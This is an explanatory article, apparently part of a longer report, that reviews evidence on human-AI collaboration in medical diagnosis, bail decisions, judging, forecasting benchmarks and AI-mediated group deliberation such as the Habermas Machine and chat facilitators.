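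Doctors and models were more accurate together because they made different mistakes. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, a single doctor listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, depending on the model, and a group of five doctors did so in 55% to 65%. When a single doctor missed it, the models listed it in 31% to 51% of cases. The models agreed with one another more often than with doctors, especially when both were wrong. These figures imply that at least one of a doctor and the best model had the correct diagnosis in about 76% of cases, compared with 66% for that model alone. For five doctors and the best model, it was about 85%. No method of merging the lists could exceed these percentages, but the increase over 66% shows how often the doctors listed a correct diagnosis that the model missed.

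Doctors could enter a single diagnosis, while the models always gave five. This makes a lone doctor look worse when a correct diagnosis counts anywhere on the list, and groups gain on that measure partly because their lists are longer. List length cannot explain the whole result, because combinations also did better when only the top-ranked diagnosis counted.

It is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to hospitals. The platform's editors may favour instructive cases over routine and very rare ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard their gains as an upper bound on the benefit in practice. No doctor in the study saw the pooled list, so the study did not test how a doctor with the final say would use one. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and adding a doctor helped the best of them least, which suggests that the benefit would be smaller with today's stronger systems.

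Co-author Vito Trianni proposes using the approach in law, disaster response and climate policy, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. The method needs questions with correct answers, an agreed vocabulary for matching answers and enough past cases to set the weights. Parts of disaster response may meet these conditions, but a dispute over who should pay for a flood barrier does not.

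### Field trials in courts

Public institutions have rarely tested AI advice by randomised trial. One exception is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a court commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature or require cash bail first. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers saw the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly selected half of these hearings. The assessment is a points formula that uses age, the current charge and criminal history to rate the risk that someone will miss court or be arrested again. A second formula turned the ratings into a recommendation, which the commissioner could ignore.

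Scoring the decisions is difficult because nobody can observe what a person who had to post bail would have done if released on a signature. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) solved this problem for the comparison between hearings with and without the score. Because the hearings were randomised, the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released should be the same in both groups. Researchers can count how many of these people the commissioners released in each group, as well as how many releases ended badly. If the commissioners released more of the people who stayed out of trouble in one group, they must have imposed needless bail on fewer people there. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in error rates between the groups, even though they cannot calculate the error rate for either group alone.

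The score made no detectable difference to accuracy in an interim sample of 1,891 first arrests. Fuller figures in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show that the commissioners departed from the recommendation in 30.1% of hearings when they could not see it and 24.5% when they could, so they did not simply ignore it. But the shifts went in both directions, and the share of people given cash bail rose only from 25.2% to 25.6%. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, an early analysis by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), found tentative signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky.

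The final results were no better with the score. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

The trial did not test whether the county would have done better by following the score automatically, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range of possible results. The score alone would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the commissioners did. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the excess was especially large for non-white arrestees. When needless bail orders and releases followed by a new offence counted equally, the comparison of total errors in predicting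 new criminal activity was inconclusive. The commissioners were clearly better only if a needless bail order counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new offence. The verdict on accuracy therefore depends partly on a value judgement about how bad each error is.

The researchers also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to decide. Its decisions were harsher than the commissioners' and contained more errors. The comparison was unfair to the model, which was given a dozen facts about each person, while the commissioner had the hearing itself. Current models are also far stronger.

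Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons for the lack of effect. First, the formula distinguished poorly between high and low risk in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Second, bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested, so even a perfect forecast could have prevented little. The second reason applies well beyond courts. For example, a better flood forecast would not protect the riverside town if the only barrier it could afford were too low.

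The Dane County tool is a fixed formula built before language models were widely used, so the trial is better evidence about how officials treat advice than about what AI can now contribute. Still, its result is consistent with *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, which finds that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pre-trial release and sentencing.

In a much larger trial of a language model, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) later randomised 1,559 trial judges in 118 Pakistani courts into three groups. The first group received an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in its use, the second received JudgeGPT but only general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, and only about a quarter of the judges in the trial had ever used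 a language model, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*.

JudgeGPT combines GPT-4 with nearly 130,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes to help with legal research and drafting. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) reports a 6.3% rise in productivity, and Mehmood says the team found no matching fall in the quality of decisions. Faster work is useful in a country with over two million pending cases, but it offers only limited encouragement to a council that hopes for more accurate decisions. Judges who took the targeted course were more likely to adopt the tool.

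### Groups that have to decide together

Most of these experiments compared one person with an assistant to one person without, and a single unaided person is easier to outperform than a committee. In the diagnosis study, an assistant that raised a single doctor's accuracy from 51% to 70% would count as a large augmentation in a meta-analysis, but that doctor would still be less accurate than five unaided colleagues together, at 78%.

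Advice that helps each member can hurt the group. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Fügener and co-authors in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but reduced the wisdom of the crowd, the advantage of a group's combined judgement over that of its members. Theory predicts this when everybody relies on the same source. An experiment that scores people one at a time would record the individual improvement but miss the loss to the group.

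A few studies mix people and AI in one group. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), chains of players searched for a hidden word. Each player made ten guesses, learned how close each was in meaning to the hidden word, and passed the best one to the next player. Chains that mixed people with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87.8 on average, compared with 65.3 for chains of Gemini alone and 72.8 for chains that mixed two AI models. The human-AI chains also beat all-human chains, although the all-human chains had caught up by the last rounds. The people tried more varied words, which kept the AI from repeatedly trying words similar to a poor guess.

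Players of that game saw a score after every guess, had no conflict of interest and never had to agree on anything. Chakravorti and colleagues came closer to a collective judgement by letting people and trained algorithms trade in the same market on whether 30 published findings would hold up in a repeat study. In most fields the mixed markets did at least as well as markets of algorithms alone, but not in marketing or education. Traders in a market still don't have to persuade one another, and nobody has to act on the price.

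Committee members talk before they decide, defer to the chair or to whoever sounds most certain, and sometimes want different things. An AI's estimate could end an argument that ought to continue, or give a quiet member grounds to speak up. To find out which happens more often, researchers would have to randomise whole committees, rather than individuals, to deliberate with or without AI, then compare the committees that used AI with those that didn't and with the AI alone. The meta-analyses also do not measure whether members keep the skills they need to catch the AI's mistakes, so researchers would have to follow the committees for long enough to find out.

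## Forecasting, where AI now matches the best human groups

Forecasting is one of the fairest ways to compare people with AI. A language model may have seen the answers to an ordinary test in its training data, but the research group Epoch AI points out that this cannot happen with events that have not happened yet. Tests on past events are weaker evidence, because hints about the outcome can leak into what the model reads. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to doubt earlier claims that AI had beaten the best human forecasters.

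Groups of people also forecast well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about one million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, although they were biased in some highly consequential areas. The best human forecasters, called superforecasters, are selected for an outstanding record in scored tournaments and are hard for an AI to match. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

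### How forecasts are scored

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a river will overtop its bank this winter and it does, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is 0.64. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

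The score rewards honesty. If an event's true chance is *q* and a forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters cannot expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. The second term depends only on the question. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability expects to score 0.25 on a coin toss, but only 0.0475 on an event with a 5% chance. Forecasters' scores are therefore comparable only if they answered the same questions, or after adjusting for question difficulty. The main comparison between AI and superforecasters relies on such an adjustment.

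### The evidence for parity

That comparison comes from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Some of its questions come from statistical series, such as share prices or records of armed conflict. Others come from forecasting platforms and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. Always giving the actual outcome a probability of about 68% would earn the model's score, and about 72% would earn the superforecasters'. The gap on market questions was still wide in early 2026, when Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave figures of 0.059 for AI and 0.039 for superforecasters.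 Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a survey published that February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the British startup Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the measured one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was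 about 15%. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

Two months later, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants that no AI had won before. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Entrants in an open contest don't all put in the same effort, and the results of a single season depend a good deal on luck.

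### Whether the human side was at its best

The main objection comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human baseline on ForecastBench dates from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news comes in. Good Judgment cites experimental evidence that teams beat individuals. It also complains that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered with little more than a database.

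The institute concedes part of this, saying that its extrapolation from the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time and that the uncertainty ranges overlap enough to suggest parity rather than an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

Good Judgment also suspects that the systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts, for example, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested this on ForecastBench's market questions, where forecasters receive the current price. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did worse than that price. None reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. On these questions, then, the superforecasters did not demonstrably improve on the price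 either.

Metaculus runs a better-matched contest between AI systems and its Pros, a group of forecasters with strong records. Both sides answer the same new questions, and the AI systems cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Each side combines its ten members' forecasts, usually by taking the median. On a scale where 0 is a tie and negative numbers favour the Pros, the AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus reports that it scored −1.25 over 99 questions in spring 2026, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the following season, a difference that chance could easily explain.

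These results address the complaint about an old baseline. But the Pros' combined forecast pools individual judgements, so it doesn't show how well ten Pros could forecast by arguing with one another. Telling the Future also notes that top forecasters already use AI for research. If the Pros did so here, the contest was partly between people with AI and AI alone, and people without AI might have done worse.

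The best individual people were still ahead in the summer of 2026, when four of the ten Pros outscored every individual AI system, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker AI systems to the team did not help it catch up. The pool of all 274 systems scored −12.08, which fits the theory that votes should count in proportion to competence.

### What people still add

Combining human and AI forecasts did not improve on AI alone in a contest to predict which business ventures would raise the most money. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) took 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They showed language models every possible pair, in both orders, and asked which project would raise more. They gave the same task to 346 managers recruited online, and asked three investors with MBAs to rank all the projects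 without using any technology.

The people's rankings correlated with the final results at between 0.04 and 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. It put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best person. Teams that mixed human and AI judgements did no better than the best model alone, and adding people could make its rankings less accurate.

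That is a demanding comparison, because nobody knew which model was best until the projects closed, and an investor choosing in advance might have picked a worse one. The managers also had no information that the models lacked, and most were not specialists in ventures. In other decisions people can have such information, as when a town councillor knows which contractor abandoned its last job.

A small pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), suggests that people use AI in very different ways, which the average does not show. Ming recruited students and local adults in Berkeley, California, and put them in teams of three. Each team discussed ten questions that were trading on the prediction market Polymarket at the time, and each member entered their own forecast. Some teams could consult a language model, and Ming later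 sorted their members by how they had used it. "Automators" took the model's answer with little thought of their own, "Validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" went back and forth with it, questioning both its reasoning and their own.

| | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Automators | 24 | 0.104 |
| Validators | 9 | 0.317 |
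| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, slightly better than people without it and much worse than the AI alone. This is augmentation without synergy, the usual result across tasks. But the nine Cyborgs did better than any of the four models, the best of which scored 0.046. The Validators did worse on average than they would have by answering 50% to every question.

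Cyborgs stood out most for intellectual humility, curiosity and a habit of considering other people's perspectives. They also did better on reasoning tests, but reasoning ability hardly predicted accuracy among all the people with AI, although it had predicted it well among people without AI. According to notes on how they worked, Cyborgs looked for events that could upset the forecast and for things the market might have missed, and left the data to the model. Validators used the model to reinforce what they already believed. A model can supply reasons for almost any guess, so someone who asks only for support may become more confident without being better informed.

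This is weak evidence for a rule about how to use AI. Team members talked to one another, so nine Cyborgs may amount to only a handful of independent cases. Ming did not assign the styles at random, and people who become Cyborgs may be better forecasters anyway. Some may also have looked up the public Polymarket price. Ming calls the findings preliminary and is preparing a larger study.

Ming also tried a version of the AI that asked questions instead of giving answers. Of its users, 30% were Cyborgs, compared with 21% of people using ordinary models. But people who would otherwise have copied the AI did no better than people without one, and users rated their satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10. Making people think harder may therefore reduce accuracy among those who would have done better by copying the AI.

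According to *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026), pooling a language model's forecast with one from a market, a crowd or a statistical method can improve the existing forecast if the model's disagreements with it tend to point towards the truth. This can happen even if the model is the less accurate of the two.

Suppose that on a certain kind of question a crowd always says 70%, a model always says 55%, and the events happen 64% of the time. The crowd is 6 points too high and the model 9 points too low, so the model is worse. But moving the crowd's forecast 40% of the way towards the model's gives exactly 64%. In general, if *g* is the existing forecast, *f* the model's and *y* the outcome (1 or 0), the best fraction to move is

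λ = −E[(*f* − *g*)(*g* − *y*)] / E[(*f* − *g*)²],

where E is the average over many questions. If the model's disagreements have no relation to the existing forecast's errors, λ is zero and the model should be ignored. If λ is negative, the forecast should move away from the model's.

Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 questions with four freely downloadable models that could not search the web. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Combining the models with those forecasts, using weights learned from earlier questions, still improved the score by 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). This is a small synergy, since the combination did better than either source alone. The models' corrections were larger where few people had traded or forecast, perhaps because a small crowd misses more.

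Showing a model the existing forecast first cut the value it could add by about half. The same formula applies when people are the weaker forecasters, so a council could have members write down their own estimates before seeing the model's, then use past results to decide how far those estimates should shift the model's.

People are most likely to improve a forecast when they know something the AI doesn't. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* reports that expert forecasters found leading AI systems weakest at judging political and business leaders' incentives and whether those leaders would follow through on their plans. If the town's barrier depends on a grant that a regional minister has promised, a councillor who has dealt with that minister for years may judge better than the AI whether the money will arrive.

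### From a forecast to a decision

Organisations already pay for AI forecasts. The startup Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. But forecasting tournaments mostly test predictions of what will happen, whereas a council deciding whether to build a barrier needs to know what would happen with and without it.

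A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome given some other event. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a commercial tool that forecasts the outcome with and without the condition, producing both forecasts together to keep them consistent. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a council deciding whether to build a barrier, because towns that build barriers differ in other ways from towns that don't.

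In a hypothetical region, 50 towns lie on dangerous rivers, where the yearly chance of a flood is 40% without a barrier and 20% with one. Another 50 lie on calm rivers, where the chances are 5% and 2.5%. Forty of the towns on dangerous rivers build barriers, as do five of those on calm rivers. In an average year, about 18% of the towns with barriers then flood, compared with 11% of those without. Someone who compared only these two rates would conclude that barriers increase the risk of flooding, although a barrier halves it in every town. The council needs a causal forecast, which compares what would happen to the same town with and without a barrier.

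Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, suggests that AI could approximate causal forecasts by making many conditional ones. A system could hold the type of river, the town's wealth and other factors fixed, and change only the barrier. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team to forecast but manageable for an AI. At least one company is trying something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method also fails if the system leaves out a factor that matters.

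About a year before that article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute still placed them below top superforecasters in November 2026, and expected better measurements within months. Cassi, however, is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*.

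Causal forecasts are hard to score because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) uses data from before each policy change on the Chinese platform Weibo to estimate what would have happened without it, so forecasts are scored against an estimate. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoid the problem by using Freeciv, a computer game in which rival civilisations develop and fight. They copy a saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and let the game continue.

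Each of the nine models in the main comparison made more accurate forecasts, on average, when it took the change into account. But in a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.360 when told of a change of government, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Adding a meaningless condition left its score almost unchanged, so the wording did not cause the worse score. Lee and colleagues tested only two kinds of change and present the results as a demonstration. Stronger models have since appeared.

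Another recent test, *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), uses simulators of real systems. It shows a model how a quantity responded to past events, then has the model forecast the response to another event. Leading language models did best overall, but while every model forecast well when the event repeated conditions it had seen, all did much worse when the event went beyond them.

This is fairly encouraging for a town that wants to raise an existing bank, as it has done before. Forecasting the effects of a first barrier is riskier, unless similar towns have built one and kept records. Long time scales add to the difficulty, since the tournaments that AI systems now win or tie cover events a few months away. In Freeciv, the average Brier score worsened from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for those 210 turns ahead. A council can check a model's forecast of next winter's river levels by spring,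 but it will have paid for the barrier long before it can check a twenty-year forecast.

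## AI mediators in small-group deliberation

Questions such as who should pay for a town's flood barrier have no ground truth, so researchers who test AI on them measure whether people come to agree, how well they argue, and how fairly the result treats the minority. A group can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, five residents may all endorse a statement because it is too vague to object to, or they may argue well without any of them changing their views.

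### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind named its AI mediator after the late German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose work shaped the theory of deliberative democracy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), that theory bases the legitimacy of a collective decision on the quality of the reasoning behind it, not only on a count of preferences. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) call the system a caucus mediator, meaning one that deals with each person privately before proposing something they might all accept.

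Suppose five residents are considering whether every household should pay the same flood charge. A round takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each resident privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and, usually, reasons for it.
2. A language model reads the five paragraphs and drafts 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each resident would rank the 16 candidates, going by what that resident wrote.
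4. A voting rule combines the five predicted rankings and selects a winner. The system runs this simulated election several times, so that it has several statements to offer.
5. The residents rank the statements on offer, and the same voting rule picks the one that goes back to the group.
6. Each resident privately writes a critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the residents rank those too.
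7. The residents say whether they prefer the first winning statement or the revised one.

The model calculates the predictions in step 3 from scores. If two statements score *x* and *y* for a resident, the predicted chance that the resident prefers the first is exp(*x*) / (exp(*x*) + exp(*y*)). A one-point lead means a 73% chance. The researchers fitted the scores to rankings that earlier participants gave.

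The voting rule has to work even when several candidate statements are nearly identical. Suppose three of five residents want a flat charge and two want a charge based on property value. If there are three near-identical statements for the flat charge and each of its supporters ranks a different one first, those statements get one first-choice vote each. The property-value statement then wins a simple count of first choices with two votes, even though most of the group ranks it last. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs, so each flat-charge statement beats the property-value statement three to two.

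An earlier version of the system added up how strongly each person was expected to agree with a statement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that this assumes strength of feeling can be compared between people, and may reward those who exaggerate. The paper also reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed.

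### How much agreement it produced

In total, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. They also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for those statements being about 20 words longer.

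This is a modest lead over novices, and it is weak evidence of how the system would compare with a professional mediator. A separate panel of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The critiques clearly helped, as participants chose the revised statement over the first about two-thirds of the time. People might prefer a revised statement just because they worked on it, so the researchers ran a further experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the system ignored some of them. Participants still ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

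Tessler and colleagues measured division by subtracting the percentage of a group in the minority on a question from the percentage in the majority. A group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two, 60 if it splits four to one, and 100 if it is unanimous. Scores rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first of three large samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

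Division did not fall in 75 comparison groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. The mediated procedure therefore reduced division more than reading did. Whether it would also do better than talking is unknown, because members of the comparison groups could not reply to one another and none of the experiments included an ordinary conversation. The procedure may also matter more than the AI, since in an exploratory analysis, views converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

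Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population. Every group discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, while views on Brexit did not change.

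The researchers checked whether the system had pushed people in these directions and found no significant link between how far its statements leaned to one side and how many people moved that way. However, every group in the assembly used the mediator, so we cannot tell how opinion would have moved without it. The assembly also heard no expert witnesses, although citizens' assemblies usually do. The system does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

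### What happened to minority views

A mediator that seeks wide endorsement could write what the majority wants. The researchers tested for this with a program that converts a text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they drew a line from a plain "no" to a plain "yes" and located every opinion and group statement along it. They used these positions to calculate how much weight the minority's opinions had in each statement. If the minority's opinions are at 0 and the majority's are at 1, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29.

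People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. The first statements weighted their opinions in exact proportion, at 0.29, and the revised statements raised the weight to 0.36. A likely explanation is that the first statement leaned towards the majority, the minority objected, and the system took the objections into account. The measure is rough because a text's position on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how strongly its author agreed or disagreed.

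Participants' own views tended to move toward the majority. In groups that began divided, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Minorities thus gained influence over the wording but tended to lose members. This could be fair, if the majority took objections seriously and that satisfied some of the objectors. It could also mean that a conciliatory text makes people give up a position they had good reason to hold. The weights would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which happened.

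Giving everyone's ranking equal weight can be unfair. Under the flood-barrier plan, the ranking of a family that would lose its house counts no more than that of a family on the hill that would pay a small charge. Spang and Coeckelbergh make this objection to the system in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that the voting rule can be changed, for example to amplify minority voices. Someone would still have to decide whose stake is larger, which is often part of the disagreement.

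### A chatbot that joins the conversation

Later experiments at Google DeepMind put an AI into a live discussion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people divided a real budget of $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members of a three-person group privately split a budget among three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then split it again. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence on the final payout.

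The first study, with 204 people, compared three language models as facilitators. The second, with 675, compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitator. One facilitator mainly summarised the discussion, while the other checked for common failures, such as agreement without reasons, and asked questions when it detected one.

The researchers measured consensus on a scale where 100 means identical splits and 25 means no more agreement than chance would produce. AI facilitation did not significantly raise consensus in either study, but there was little room for improvement because the median score after discussion was already 91.1 in the first round. In this task, people who just talked usually came close to agreeing. That makes the lack of an ordinary conversation in the Habermas Machine experiments seem a more serious limitation, although dividing money among good causes is easier than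 settling immigration policy.

Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and many of them said that it made the discussion more inclusive. The transcripts of the second study do not bear this out:

| | No facilitator | Summarising | Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words from the three people | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |
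| Inequality (variance in messages per person) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

People spoke about as unequally with a facilitator as without one. The summarising AI wrote more than all three people together. In the first study, participants liked the two wordiest models best, although these wrote roughly five times as much as the group. The message counts show that participants' sense of inclusion is poor evidence that quieter members are speaking more. They do not measure whether people felt heard, since someone who speaks once and gets a proper answer may have more influence than someone who speaks five times.

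The facilitators also changed how groups divided the money. Groups with the questioning facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups without one, and groups with the summarising facilitator gave it 3.8 points less. A difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand studies, though Parisi and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because they had not planned the study around it. They noticed in the transcripts that the facilitators often restated a split that one person had suggested, which could make an unusual proposal the starting point for everyone else's arguments.

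None of this makes the new allocations worse. There is no correct share for the Global Fund for Women, and a human chair who summarised the discussion would influence it too, though the studies had no human facilitators for comparison. But unlike a variety of human chairs, one model used everywhere could push many committees in the same direction. Members would have trouble noticing because the level of agreement in each committee would look normal, so it matters a great deal who controls the mediator.

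### Reflection before the discussion

An AI can also prepare people for a discussion and then stay out of it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

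Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked with a chatbot that asked what they believed, what they knew, what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Its instructions were to remain neutral and not to press anyone to change their mind. Others answered similar questions alone, in writing. The rest watched an unrelated video. The groups then talked by text, with no AI present.

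Li and colleagues judged the discussions using the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed from Habermas's ideas. It scores how well people justify their views, how respectfully they treat other groups and counterarguments, and whether they try to build consensus. A bare "I'm against it" scores low. In one high-scoring message, the writer granted that facial recognition had advantages, objected that scanning everyone in public went too far, and suggested searches after a crime, with a warrant.

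Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (*d* = 0.31), with about 62% of the chatbot groups scoring above the median video group. They also scored higher than the groups that had reflected in writing (*d* = 0.27), which did no better than the video groups. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start (*d* = 0.38).

The language model that served as the chatbot, Gemma 4, also did the scoring, so its scores might be biased towards the kind of language the chatbot encourages. Li and colleagues found that these scores agreed well with those of a second Google model and with human judgements of 108 messages. The index also rewards the form of an argument, so a courteous, well-structured case can score highly even if its facts are wrong.

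Overall, opinions shifted by about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale, and in the same direction, whether people prepared with the chatbot, wrote alone or watched the video. The timing differed, however. During the seven minutes of preparation, 30% of the chatbot's users changed their rating, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video. The video group caught up during the discussion. People who wrote alone ended with slightly more extreme views than the video group, which fits the idea that people thinking alone tend to look for reasons to believe what they already believe.

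This is the best evidence so far that AI can improve how people argue with one another, but it comes from a single half-hour session, and everyone in a group had prepared in the same way. In a town meeting, some residents would skip the preparation, and nobody has tested whether the benefit would remain. An ordinary chatbot might also have a different effect, since companies design chatbots to answer questions rather than ask them.

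### Why people trust the mediator

Tessler and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had generated the group statements. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg responded in a letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*. They argue that participants may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, and that this trust may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method or the tuning of the models.

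The researchers chose which statements to train the AI mediator on, what objective to give it and how to count the votes, and other reasonable choices could have produced a different group statement. If residents endorse the statement because they take it for a neutral account of what they have in common, their endorsement is weaker evidence of common ground. The charity studies make this concern more concrete, because participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators shifted the money.

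*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to take part in a deliberation if AI was to facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. An AI label might therefore lower a statement's ratings instead of raising them. The German and British results do not conflict, because the German participants were judging the idea of AI facilitation, while the British participants were judging actual statements.

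In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra calls for research on whether people judge the same statement differently when they think an AI wrote it. Researchers could test this with a simple experiment in which half of the groups see a statement attributed to the AI and the other half see the same statement attributed to a human mediator.

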